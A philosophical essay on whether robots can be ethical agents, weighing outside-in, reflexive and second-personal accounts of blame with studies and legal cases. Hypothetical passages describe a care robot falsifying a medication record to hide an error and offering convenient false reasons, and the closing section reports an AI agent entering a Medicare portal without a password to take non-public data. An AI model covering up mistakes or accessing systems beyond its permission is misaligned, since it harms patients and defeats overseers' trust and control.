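The same thing could happen with the care robot. If the family asked why it gave the wrong drug, a robot that knew itself only from how others saw it might offer whatever reason they would find most natural. It might say it had been in a hurry when it had misread a label. It would understand that they blamed it without understanding what it had done wrong. People may sometimes be in this position too, especially if Carruthers is right that they have to interpret their own behaviour. But part of holding someone answerable is asking for reasons, which has little point if the reply only repeats what the questioner already assumes.

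### From the judgement of others to an "ought"

Dix introduces ethics through three questions an agent might ask. It can ask how its actions will materially affect others. A reflexive agent also asks "how will others consider my actions?", and perhaps "how will others consider I considered my actions?" If a patient is asleep when her medicine is due, the care robot might ask whether a delay will harm her, whether the nurse will think the delay careless, and whether the nurse will believe that the robot weighed the risk or simply forgot. *No good deed goes unpunished* (2021) explains that anyone who wants to manage a reputation has to anticipate how others will interpret her intentions as well as her actions.

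Dix calls shame and obligation second-order emotions because they depend on questions like these. A nurse who is ashamed of a mistake sees herself as her colleagues would see her. Dix then quotes Psalm 139, in which God perceives the speaker's thoughts from afar, and says it is "just a short step to an internalised 'ought'".

He does not describe that step, but it resembles the last of his four stages, in which the man with the spear stopped thinking about the woman's view of his intentions and was left with an "I". In the same way, an agent that has often asked "What would they say I ought to do?" might come to ask only "What ought I to do?" The God of the psalm would be a halfway point, because an observer who is always present works much like a conscience.

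Dropping the other people changes the agent's reason for restraint. "They would blame me for this" is a reason not to get caught, while "I ought not to do this" is a reason not to do it even if nobody will ever find out. The five-year-olds who stole less when another child was watching were responding to the prospect of blame. Restraint is poor evidence that anyone has internalised an "ought". The children left the sticker in about three-quarters of cases even when they were alone, but the chimpanzees left the food untouched about as often, presumably for other reasons.

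The reflexive account does not need the theory about evolution and childhood, because it specifies what an agent must grasp, however the agent came to grasp it. If engineers gave the care robot a complete record of its own goals first, and a model of the nurses' opinions only later, it could still know that the nurses hold it answerable. Conversely, Dix could be right about how people acquired selves and wrong about ethical agency, since the way people learn something need not be part of what they learn.

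The theory would matter more if it showed that an agent could know itself *only* through others. Keshet, for example, holds that a responsible agent must attribute its actions to itself. If only an agent that models how others see it could do that, his view would require such a model too. The studies of infants don't show this dependence. They concern the order in which human abilities appear, and a machine might acquire them in a different order.

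### Prediction, recognition and concern

Dix's descriptions of a reflexive agent do not distinguish three things that an agent could have separately. He writes that we may soon have machines that "know they would be perceived as doing wrong". This requires *prediction*, which means that the agent works out how others will judge its acts. He defines a reflexive agent as one that perceives that others perceive it as an ethical agent. This requires *recognition*, which means that the agent represents others as holding it answerable. When he starts from shame and obligation, he seems to require *concern*, which means that this representation moves the agent, as shame moves people.

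A program can predict blame without recognizing it. A hospital could train one on old complaint forms to forecast which events will upset families. The program might forecast complaints about a wrong drug and about cold soup in the same way, without understanding that people blame cooks but not soup. To recognize blame, the care robot would have to understand that difference. It would have to expect the family to ask it for reasons, and to see that some reasons would excuse it and others would not. Even then, it might be indifferent to the family's blame and treat it as just another fact about the ward.

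Engelmann and colleagues report the psychologist Robin Banerjee's view that five-year-olds can work out what others think of them but don't yet care. Their own results count against this view, since the five-year-olds in the sticker game changed their behaviour when another child was watching. Earlier studies had asked children to explain their concerns in words, which may have been too hard for them.

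Children may even care how others see them before they recognize that they are being judged. *Early Reputation Management* (2018) reports that three-year-olds were more generous after exposure to eyes, and *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* (2020) suggests that infants feel some pride at approval and some shame at disapproval within their first year. An infant can hardly be thinking that other people hold her answerable. Perhaps shame begins as a direct response to a frown and only later depends on thoughts about what others think. If so, a robot might need some sensitivity to approval before it learned to model others' opinions.

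Someone can also care about being judged without caring about having done wrong. Klafka and Liszkowski (2021), in *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds*, let 55 children share stickers with an anonymous child. When other children later asked them in a staged video call how many stickers they had given, they overstated the number because they cared how they looked. A care robot with the same kind of concern might alter the medication record to hide a mistake before the ward sister could read it. It could still be an ethical agent, because ethical agents do sometimes cover up their mistakes. But if it felt shame in the fuller sense, it would also mind the mistake itself.

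The reflexive account is most plausible if it requires both recognition and concern. The complaint program might qualify if recognition were not required, and it is hard to see how other people's judgement could become an "ought" for an agent that did not care about it. Requiring concern brings the account closer to the capacity account, since being open to shame is a feature of the agent itself. The two still differ because the reflexive account requires the agent to care about how others see it. A robot that looked after the patient carefully but cared only about her health would not qualify.

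### Cooley, Mead and Buber

The American sociologist Charles Horton Cooley had already included feeling in such an account in 1902. He described a "looking-glass self" with three elements. People imagine how they appear to someone else, imagine how that person judges their appearance, and feel something like pride or mortification as a result.

The philosopher George Herbert Mead, in lectures published in 1934, divided the self into a "me" and an "I". The "me" consists of the attitudes a person has adopted from others, and the "I" is the person's response to them. Dix also holds that "me" comes before "I", but his "I" is a picture of one's own intentions learned from others, so it is closer to Mead's "me". The difference matters for ethics because a person's response, Mead's "I", can go against those attitudes. A nurse may refuse to skip a safety check even though she knows everyone on the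 ward expects her to. A robot that had only adopted the ward's attitudes would see nothing wrong with skipping it.

Dix's main inspiration is the religious philosopher Martin Buber, and he cites neither Cooley nor Mead. Buber's *I and Thou* (1923) contrasts meeting someone as a "You" with dealing with something as an "It". Buber thought the "I" emerges from relationships of the first kind, and Dix would give robots Buber's "longing for relationship" as a basic drive. Yet the people in Dix's four stages model one another mainly to gain an advantage or avoid a fight, which is closer to dealing with an "It". A care robot that predicted the family's anger only to limit the damage would be treating them the same way. For Buber's idea to contribute to the account, the robot has to care what the family thinks because it values its relationship with them.

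### Whether others still have to see it

Dix is inconsistent about how the reflexive account relates to the outside-in account. In his introduction, he says a reflexive approach "would add to" the view that a robot is an ethical agent when we see it as one. This suggests that others must see the robot as an ethical agent and that the robot must know they do. In his section on ethics, he says a robot gains this status "not so much when others perceive it as such" but when it perceives their view of it. Here the robot's perception seems to replace theirs.

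"Not so much" could express only a shift of emphasis, and "perceives" in its strict sense requires the robot to be right about what others think. On that reading, both passages require others to see the robot as an ethical agent, and the later one adds that this is not enough. The reflexive account would then be a stricter version of the outside-in account, not a rival to it. It would also have some of the same difficulties. For example, the new ward sister could still end the robot's ethical agency by changing the nurses' minds, even if the robot never found out.

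If the robot's perception replaces other people's, the definition risks being circular. The robot would be an ethical agent when it believes that others believe it is an ethical agent. To know what the others believe, we need to know what an ethical agent is, but the definition explains this only through the robot's beliefs about their beliefs. We can avoid the circle by describing the others' attitude without using the term. They expect the robot to meet a standard, and they blame it or ask it for reasons when it doesn't. The robot is then an ethical agent when it believes they have this attitude towards it. This is the best version of the account, but it leaves open whether the robot's belief has to be correct.

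### Mistaken beliefs about being judged

In the earlier example, the nurses scold the care robot all week but tell a researcher that a machine cannot do wrong. The robot, which never hears this conversation, might reasonably conclude from the scolding that they hold it answerable. It is not an ethical agent on the strict reading of "perceives", because the nurses don't actually hold it answerable, but it is one on the looser reading.

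The looser reading has some merit, because a mistaken belief about being judged can guide an agent just as a true one does. Engelmann and colleagues mention an experiment by Piazza, Bering and Ingram in which six-year-olds behaved more prosocially in the presence of an imaginary person than when unobserved. Similarly, an adult who feels ashamed because she wrongly thinks a neighbour saw her steal is no less an ethical agent. If ethical agency consists in governing oneself in light of other people's judgement, it seems arbitrary to make it depend on a conversation the robot knows nothing about.

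Unlike the robot, which is wrong about its whole position on the ward, the woman is wrong about only one occasion. She lives among people who generally do hold her answerable, and she learned from them what blame is. A defender of the capacity account would add that she is an ethical agent because she understood what she was doing when she stole, so her example does not show that believing one is judged could make anything an ethical agent.

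Some mistaken beliefs should clearly not count. Engineers could store the sentence "The nurses hold you answerable" in the robot's memory so that nothing the nurses did would ever change it. That robot would have a sentence about the nurses but no model of them. The looser reading must therefore also require the robot's belief to respond to evidence, so that it would expect less blame if the nurses stopped scolding it and more if they began to ask for its reasons. With that condition, the looser reading fits the reflexive account better than the strict one does. Of the two robots, only the one that learned from the scolding is then an ethical agent.

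### Unrecognised and accidental agents

So a machine could be an ethical agent without anyone realising. The hospital might wipe the care robot's memory as a routine repair, without asking whether it deserved this, while the robot was expecting the family's blame and preparing to explain itself. Even if the staff looked for signs of ethical agency, they might not be able to tell, because a robot that apologises may recognise that people blame it or may be following a script that makes it say "sorry" after every error.

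A machine could also become an ethical agent without anybody intending it. Dix suggests that engineers might give a robot reflexive models for some other purpose, such as making it more emotionally expressive. To look sympathetic at the right moment, a robot has to anticipate how people will interpret its expressions. Engineers might also add something like shame to help the robot learn. Dix's simple computational model of regret made a program learn a card game five to ten times faster, and he thinks modelled shame could improve learning in social interactions.

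Such a robot would still be some way from ethical agency on the version of the account that requires recognition and concern. It might know that it looks sad to a patient without knowing that she blames it, and a signal that makes it avoid disapproved actions may not amount to shame. Dix thinks there is arguably no hard difference between an emotion and an emulated one, but someone who believes that shame has to be felt will disagree. Engineers could still add much of what is missing for ordinary commercial reasons. A hospital would want a robot that could tell an angry relative from a sad one, work out whether she was angry with the robot, and give her an explanation she would accept.

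## Accounts that require both

Some philosophers think an agent is answerable only if other people hold it answerable and it can take up what they say to it. They would say that neither the pig on trial nor the robot that expects blame from people who see it as a tool is an ethical agent. Most versions of this view go back to a lecture by P. F. Strawson.

### Resentment and the objective attitude

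In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) wanted to settle a dispute about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything people do. One side defended blame and punishment because they improve people's behavior, which they could do even if determinism is true. The other side replied that nobody really deserves blame unless determinism is false. Strawson thought both had lost sight of how people deal with one another. If a man treads on a woman's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but she will resent the contempt in a way she won't resent the accident.

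Reactive attitudes such as resentment rest on a demand that people show one another some regard. If a careless nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, the patient may resent it, the woman in the next bed may be indignant on her behalf, and the nurse may feel guilty. Strawson thought that these attitudes have common roots, and that nobody recognisably human would have one kind without a trace of the others. He lists obligation and shame among the attitudes people take towards themselves, and Dix develops the reflexive account from these emotions. Strawson therefore includes both what the outside-in account requires of other people and what the reflexive account requires of the agent.

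People withhold resentment for two kinds of reason, which later philosophers call excuses and exemptions. An excuse, such as "she didn't know" or "someone pushed her", shows that she meant no harm this time, though she is still a responsible person. An exemption, such as "he's only a child", shows that resenting him is generally inappropriate. The same fact about the care robot could support either one. If a smudged label misled the robot, the ward sister might excuse it by saying that it couldn't have known, as she would of a nurse. She would then be treating it as something that might otherwise have done wrong. Or she might exempt it by saying that it's only a machine.

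People tend to take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude* towards someone who is exempt. They see him as someone to manage, treat or train. They may fear or pity him, but they can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. People can also take this attitude towards an ordinary adult for a while, perhaps to escape the strain of an argument, but Strawson doubted that anyone could keep it up. Most people take the objective attitude towards machines at first, so a robot would have to give them some reason to abandon it.

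### Blame as a demand

In 1987 the philosopher Gary Watson explained why the target's abilities matter. He called the reactive attitudes "incipiently forms of communication". Someone who resents a wrong is making a demand of the wrongdoer, even if she says nothing, and there is no point in making a demand of something that cannot understand it. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, give the example of someone whose house a hurricane has destroyed. She may be furious with the hurricane, but her fury isn't a reactive attitude, because the hurricane, like the pig, cannot enter into a dialogue with her.

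Watson noticed that, on this view, a man so evil that moral demands mean nothing to him could not take up anyone's blame, so his extreme evil would exempt him from responsibility for his crimes. The philosopher Robert H. Wallace describes this as one of two damning problems for Strawson's theory, which seems to count only actual members of the moral community as responsible. Morrison and colleagues accept something close to this consequence. They hold that psychopaths are not moral agents because they do not acknowledge that other people have any authority to make demands of them. The friends of Dix's sociopath, who still expect him to behave, would then be managing him, whatever they believe they are doing.

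### Returning the stance

Dennett's *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) had already included both requirements among its six necessary conditions for being a person. A person must be rational, and others must be able to ascribe beliefs and desires to it. Others must take a certain stance towards it, and it must be able to return that stance. It must also be capable of language and of a special kind of self-consciousness. Dennett did not think meeting all six was enough to make something a person in the moral sense, accountable for what it does.

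The condition that others take a stance toward the agent resembles the outside-in account, but it requires less of them. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, explains Dennett's intentional stance, which means interpreting a thing's behaviour as if beliefs and desires governed its choices. People take this stance toward a chess program when they say it wants to protect its queen, but they don't blame the program for losing.

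The condition that the thing can return the stance resembles the reflexive account in requiring theory of mind, but a robot could treat the nurses as having beliefs and desires without ever considering what they believe about the robot itself. For example, a care robot that fetched a chair because it saw that a nurse wanted to sit down would be returning the stance, but it would not yet be a reflexive agent.

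*On the very idea of criteria for personhood* challenges the practice of drawing up such lists. It argues that we normally identify a creature as a person before we look for reason or language in it, and that doing so partly enables us to find them. Parents talk to a baby long before it can answer. We usually identify persons by their biology, so outside science fiction we include hardly anything but human beings. If this is right, the two sides of answerability are not independent. If a colleague and a robot used the same words, the nurses might hear an explanation from the colleague but only output from the robot, and then conclude that the robot could not explain itself.

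### Recognising a claim

The philosopher Stephen Darwall adds that the agent must be able to recognise demands that others are entitled to make, and respond to them properly. He calls this ability *second-personal competence*. Suppose a patient tells the care robot to stop lifting her arm because it hurts. The robot might stop because pain slows recovery, in which case her objection is just another piece of information, which it could have got from a sensor. Or it might stop because the arm is hers and she is entitled to say who moves it. Her demand then gives the robot a reason that did not exist before she made it.

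Morrison and colleagues divide this competence into three abilities. The agent must recognise that others can give it reasons by making claims on it. It must be able to consider its conduct from their point of view and give their claims weight because they made them, though it does not have to do whatever they ask. And it must respond appropriately, either by justifying what it did or by admitting fault, making amends and changing its behaviour.

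They apply the theory to companies, which bear comparison with robots because a company has no feelings of its own. Their leading example dates from April 2017, when David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, suffered serious injuries as he was being forced off a United Airlines flight. The airline first tried to blame him, and this made the public angrier still. People were reacting to how the company answered them as well as to what had happened on the plane. Morrison and colleagues propose three conditions for a company to be a moral agent:

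- *Attitude.* Others can form reactive attitudes towards the company itself, and not just towards its staff.
- *Address.* Others can start a dialogue with the company by expressing those attitudes. Everyone must have access to some channel, directly or through a representative, and what they say must reach the people who make the company's decisions. Hiring someone to read complaints on Twitter is not enough if the reader never passes them on.
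- *Authority.* The company has the three abilities that make up second-personal competence. A company that listens to complaints only because bad publicity hurts sales does not meet this condition.

These conditions are functional, meaning they concern what the company's procedures do, not whether anything in the company feels guilty. Morrison and colleagues do not claim any existing company meets them.

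If the same conditions applied to the care robot, its ethical agency would depend partly on the hospital's complaints procedure. A family whose letters all went to the manufacturer's help desk would be writing about the robot without ever addressing it. Morrison and colleagues accept a similar result for companies, since they think a state weakens companies' claim to moral agency when it blocks social media. They also deny that a secret society could be a moral agent, because outsiders cannot resent or address something they have never heard of. But if the society had been poisoning wells, people who discovered it would surely say it had been doing wrong all along. Secrecy would have protected it from blame without making it innocent. The Attitude and Address conditions are more plausible if they require only that people could hold the agent answerable once they knew about it, which is close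 to the "would" reading of the outside-in account.

The comparison between companies and robots has limits. Laukyte argues that artificial agents should have rights like those of companies and other group agents if they meet the same conditions, including the ability to judge that a situation involves harm or unfairness. But according to Morrison and colleagues, a company could consider its conduct from someone else's point of view because its members can do so and the company combines their judgements. The care robot has no members, so engineers would have to build the ability some other way.

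Some philosophers also think that feeling is indispensable. David Shoemaker, as Morrison and colleagues report him, holds that angry blame demands remorse, which involves painfully grasping what one did from the victim's perspective. Without the pain, he argues, the victim could never be sure that an apology was sincere. Morrison and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure of this with human beings either. People can at most hope for a credible sign, and a change of policy that requires sacrifice might be one. This reply addresses Shoemaker's point about evidence, but not the demand that the wrongdoer feel remorse for its own sake.

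### Becoming responsible by being treated as responsible

The philosopher Victoria McGeer thinks people become able to respond to blame partly because others treat them as if they already could. A father who asks his four-year-old why she hit her brother may know she has no good answer, but by expecting one he teaches her to look for reasons, and eventually to look for them before she acts. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) calls this a scaffolding view and groups McGeer with philosophers who think people need blame and praise both to develop responsible agency and to maintain it.

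McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as partly a consequentialist. Morrison and colleagues read him as denying that the good effects of blame could be the right basis for it. They borrow Darwall's point that nobody can resent a person just because resentment would be useful. A nurse who scolds the care robot only because scolding improves its performance is training it. McGeer could reply that the father's question works because he sincerely wants an answer. The practice of asking might be justified by its effects even if nobody thinks about those effects when asking.

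It is unclear whether the same process could work for a machine that learns from human responses. Human approval already shapes what chatbots do, because developers commonly train them on people's judgements of which answer is better. But the people making these judgements do not ask the chatbot to account for the worse answer. If the nurses could correct the care robot equally well by pressing a red button after each mistake, holding it responsible would have contributed nothing.

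McGeer's view applies to the robot only if the content of the blame makes a difference. The daughter might tell the robot that it could have asked her mother her name. If the robot concluded that it should also ask patients their names before taking blood, it would have learned something from the complaint that it could not have learned from a button. The robot would already need some grasp of reasons to do this, but so does the four-year-old.

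Unlike children, machines can also be copied. If people on one ward spend two years asking the care robot for its reasons, and the hospital then installs a copy on another ward, the copy has all the abilities that the first ward helped to produce, although nobody has ever held the copy itself answerable. If others are needed only to develop these abilities, the copy is as much an ethical agent as the original. If others are also needed to maintain them, a copy that goes on learning might lose them if people on its ward treat it as an appliance.

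### Robots in the moral community

Gogoshin argues that some robots could be responsible members of the moral community. She starts from Strawson's idea that we can find out what responsible agency is by looking at our practices of blame and praise. People cannot observe one another's motives, so these practices mostly respond to behaviour. Someone who helps a stranger only to impress bystanders gets the same praise as someone who helps out of kindness. Gogoshin concludes that the practices require only the capacity to behave reliably in line with moral norms, and that a robot with this capacity would be responsible. Acting for moral reasons is a higher achievement, which many adults may never reach. Gogoshin leaves it to others to determine whether engineers can build a robot that follows moral norms.

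This requires less of the agent than Watson or Darwall do, since a robot could keep every rule on the ward without understanding a complaint. Gogoshin also says that adults who constantly break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them, although others treat them as responsible. Oddly, a nurse who had stolen from patients every week for years would then be less responsible than one who had stolen once.

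Gogoshin also describes a proposal by Daniel Tigard, who uses a theory that distinguishes several kinds of responsibility. One concerns an agent's character, another its regard for others, and another its judgements. A machine might be responsible in one of these ways but not the others. For example, the care robot might be able to defend its judgement about a label while having no regard for the patient.

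Dorsch (2025), in a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Mindshaping*, comes closer to McGeer. Mindshaping is the process by which people mould one another's minds to fit shared norms, and Dorsch suggests that a social robot could go through it too. The robot would learn to represent mental states, keep up with changing norms, and eventually interpret and regulate itself. It might then meet the criteria for moral and legal personhood. He advises against trying this because people would have to look after the welfare of such robots, which would use up care they already owe to other humans, animals and the environment.

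### A complaint and an answer

A complete exchange makes the differences between these accounts easier to see. After the patient falls ill, her daughter asks the care robot why it gave her mother the wrong drug. The robot explains about the swapped beds and the out-of-date wristbands. The daughter replies that it could have asked her mother for her name. The robot agrees that it was wrong, says it is sorry, and asks the ward sister to check every other patient who has moved beds. From then on, it asks for each patient's name before giving out a drug.

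| | Outside-in account | Reflexive account | Second-personal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complaint** | The daughter blames the robot itself. | The robot believes that she holds it answerable. | She can address the robot, and it recognises her right to complain. |
| **Explanation** | She expects reasons from it. | It understands that some reasons would excuse it in her eyes and others would not. | It gives its actual reasons, because it owes them to her. |
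| **Apology** | She takes the apology as the robot's own. | It cares that she thinks it did wrong. | It admits fault because it has judged her complaint to be justified. |
| **Changed conduct** | She expects it to do better. | Nothing more, though caring about her judgement may lead it to change. | It commits itself to the new check as a result of what it concluded. |

The table uses the version of the reflexive account that requires recognition and concern. Gogoshin's account requires only the last step, and strictly speaking only the capacity for it, so a robot that silently began to check names would qualify.

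The apology is the hardest step to judge from outside. Strawson says that asking for forgiveness is partly admitting that one's attitude deserved resentment and partly giving that attitude up, and that forgiving is accepting this and letting go of the resentment. If the robot had no attitude towards the patient, it has nothing to give up, and the daughter could stop being angry with it but could not forgive it. If it had treated her mother's safety as less important than finishing its round on time, and no longer does, she has at least something to forgive.

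### What blame and punishment can do

If blame is a demand, addressing it to a target makes sense only if the target can respond, though blame may still serve other purposes. Morrison and colleagues compare punishing companies to training a dog. We rebuke a dog to change its behaviour and do not expect it to give reasons. Similarly, we usually fine companies to change the incentives of the people who run them. This is the objective attitude, which does not require the dog or the company to be a moral agent. The hospital can likewise retrain the care robot or take it off the ward without deciding whether it did wrong.

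If punishment is a way of addressing the wrongdoer, punishing the robot would have to bring it to see what it had done. Wiping its memory would prevent this, because the robot would no longer know that it had done anything. Someone who thinks the robot deserves to be wiped, as Dix imagines people might, needs another justification, such as retribution.

Gogoshin accepts that foreseeable robots cannot feel guilt, and also warns that blaming them would create a "blame vacuum". The family would be angry, nobody would answer them, and the robot might become a scapegoat for the people who built or bought it. Gogoshin proposes setting up institutions that take responsibility when a wrongdoer cannot. At the hospital, a named member of staff might have to explain the mistake to the family and arrange compensation. Gogoshin would extend this to people who cannot make amends themselves, perhaps because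 of addiction or mental illness.

### Whether responding is only conditioning

Gogoshin's account of blame also raises a doubt about every view that requires a response. Blame is unpleasant, so people learn to avoid whatever brings it on. In Gogoshin's example, a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment only attaches an unpleasant consequence to breaking the promise and is not what made it wrong. The man may keep his next promise just to avoid that consequence. Gogoshin says people program one another in this way. If so, what Watson and Darwall call taking up a demand may be only conditioning, in people as well as in robots.

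One reply is that people care about reasons more than this suggests. The friend's resentment would fade if he learned that the man had been taking his child to hospital, even though the friend still had to carry the boxes himself. Gogoshin objects that people often invent their reasons afterwards, and that nobody can check them. But people sometimes catch one another doing this, and evidence about someone's reasons can count even when it is unreliable.

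Conditioning and understanding also lead to different behaviour when a complaint is unjustified. Suppose the daughter is furious because the robot refused to give her mother a second dose of painkiller an hour after the first. A robot that had only learned to avoid anger would hand over the dose next time. A robot that understood the complaint would explain why the dose was dangerous and keep refusing, though it might admit that it should have called a doctor about the pain. Engineers might produce such a robot by rewarding and correcting it thousands of times. If it could then deal sensibly with new kinds of complaint, conditioning would explain how it learned to respond to reasons, as it may partly explain how children do.

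## How people and courts treat artificial agents

Nobody has built the care robot, but psychologists can already study how people respond when a machine treats them badly. Defenders of the outside-in account can take the results as evidence about which machines are ethical agents, while everyone else can take them only as evidence of what people believe, perhaps mistakenly.

### A robot that withheld a prize

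Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Robovie gave a short lesson on bonsai trees, complimented the student and made a dry joke. It then ran a scavenger hunt with a $20 prize and, as the researchers had planned, got the student's score wrong and withheld the prize the student had earned. Some students accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

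Afterwards, in interviews that lasted about 50 minutes, 65 per cent of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On average, they held it less accountable than a human but more accountable than a vending machine.

*Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) lists the interview questions. Students rated the human, the robot and the vending machine from 1 to 7 for responsibility and for accountability. They also discussed whether Robovie had feelings or free will, and whether they could forgive it. One student thought Robovie would be easy to forgive, like a dog that has tracked mud over the furniture, because one could say it was just a robot. In the terms later philosophers apply to Strawson's theory, that is an exemption rather than forgiveness.

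A person at a computer in a nearby office controlled Robovie, and the interviewers revealed this only in the interview. Robovie therefore fails the first of Sullins's requirements, that nobody else directly controls the robot. The students did hold Robovie accountable, so the deception makes no difference if the outside-in account counts people's actual responses. But if the account counts how people would respond under suitable conditions, the deception matters a great deal, because a student who knew about the operator might have blamed the operator instead.

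### Judging an act without blaming the agent

People can also think that a machine behaved badly without holding it responsible. In one experiment, 402 Americans watched videos in which either a woman or a robot, both called Ray, responded to moral dilemmas. Some viewers saw Ray uphold norms such as fairness and loyalty, and others saw Ray violate them. Viewers rated the violations as worse than the good conduct, and their ratings differed little between the woman and the robot.

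In a smaller version of the experiment, 92 people put the same dilemmas to Ray in person. They generally held Ray more responsible for violating norms than for upholding them, a difference that had barely appeared among people who watched the videos. Meeting an agent face to face may make people more willing to hold it responsible. But the 92 were volunteers from one city, while the 402 were roughly representative of the country. The researchers also could not randomly assign people to the woman or the robot, because the robot was too large to keep moving.

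When the woman behaved badly in person, people's lower trust in her was linked to holding her responsible. People also trusted the robot less when it behaved badly, but not because they held it responsible. People usually treat tools this way, as when a nurse stops trusting an infusion pump without blaming it.

Thinking highly of a machine's moral judgement is also different from holding the machine answerable. Someone may consider a textbook on medical ethics reliable without holding the book answerable for anything. In a study published in 2026, people questioned Delphi, an AI system trained to answer moral questions, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated both versions highly for moral competence and considered them trustworthy, but hesitated to rely on such systems in future. They also criticised Delphi for not justifying its answers. This criticism comes closer to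 holding Delphi answerable, as the outside-in account requires, because people expect reasons from an agent they hold answerable. But someone may also want an adviser's reasons just to check the advice.

### Ratings of machines, animals and companies

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* compares a much wider range of things. Its 975 participants matched the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each saw pictures and short descriptions of 13 things, drawn at random from a list of 14 AIs and 12 other things, and rated them on scales from 0 to 100. The moral agency score averages their ratings of how morally wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.

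An adult human scored 94 and a plate 9. The AIs ranged from 23, for the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba, to 55, for a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* found no significant difference between the scores of the Tesla and a chimpanzee, or between those of ChatGPT and a cat. If ChatGPT's score were enough to make it an ethical agent on the outside-in account, cats would be ethical agents too. Few people would accept that, so a defender of the account has to say that giving something a moderate score falls short of seeing it as an ethical agent.

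The first of the two questions also measures something other than blame. A person might answer that it would be very wrong for a car to harm someone because the harm would be terrible, but still think the car could not be guilty. This could help explain the Tesla's score, since a car can kill people. Participants thought Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, was better than any other AI at planning and self-control, but they gave it a clearly lower score for moral agency than the Tesla.

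Dix claims that most people, if pressed, place a company's ethical responsibility on its directors or on whoever carried out the deed. Nobody pressed the participants on this, and they gave a corporation a far higher score for moral agency than any of the AIs. Dix could still be right about what they would say on reflection, but their first answers suggest that people find it easier to hold a company responsible than a machine.

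### Blaming the machine and excusing its maker

Some writers worry that blaming machines might lead people to blame humans less. A journalist writing in *Time* about Robovie feared that if robots are to blame then, in effect, nobody is. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* warns that people who see a chatbot as a moral agent may hold its developers less responsible.

The philosophers Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer ran an experiment in which 513 people read about a human, a group or an AI-driven robot that knowingly risked causing substantial harm. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, each agent decided to use a fertiliser that polluted groundwater, and people blamed the robot to some degree, though less than the human or the corporation. Stuart and Kneer also investigated whether people blamed the robot because they were willing to ascribe a guilty state of mind to it.

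Other experiments suggest that people judge different kinds of machines differently. One compared reactions to five agents that had broken the same norms. People blamed an ordinary human and a cyborg most, and gave an advanced robot about half the maximum blame on the scale. In other studies, people were more willing to punish humanlike robots and held more autonomous crime-prediction systems more responsible.

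These comparisons show that people blame machines, but not that they blame the makers less as a result, because blame isn't a fixed quantity that people have to divide up. A family can blame a nurse for giving the wrong drug and blame the hospital just as much for leaving her alone with forty patients. To find out whether blaming the care robot excuses its manufacturer, researchers would have to ask how much people blame each, and whether they blame the manufacturer more when they see the robot as a mere tool. Unlike the participants in most experiments, a court hearing a claim for damages has to decide who must pay.

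### A chatbot before a tribunal

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a company came close to arguing that its chatbot should be held responsible for what it said. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused the reduction because its policy did not allow applications after travel. Another page on the website stated the policy correctly.

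Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

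The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerns legal responsibility, which differs from ethical agency. But it shows an institution refusing to let a company avoid responsibility by blaming its machine. Moffatt had relied on what the chatbot told him, but he brought his claim against the airline.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws denying legal personhood to AI in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals, features of the environment and inanimate objects, so it does not show that people in Idaho had begun to see chatbots as persons. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might one day have the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. In 2020, it stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience.

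Such laws prevent a court from treating the care robot as a defendant, but a family can still resent it. How much the laws matter on the outside-in account therefore depends on whether "others see it as one" refers to people's attitudes or to their institutions.

### The Medicare breach

A case from 2026 shows how a government, a company and the public can respond to the same machine. OpenAI had asked one of its agents to research public spending on medicine in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts in order the government documents released on 23 November, which describe an internal agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal without a password and retrieved public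 and non-public data. The portal belonged to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

OpenAI and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, both handled the breach as a technical fault at first. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed a public address for reporting security weaknesses. Services Australia staff noticed the email about a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said the company had not gone straight to ministers because people "were thinking about this as a technical situation", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits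 response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

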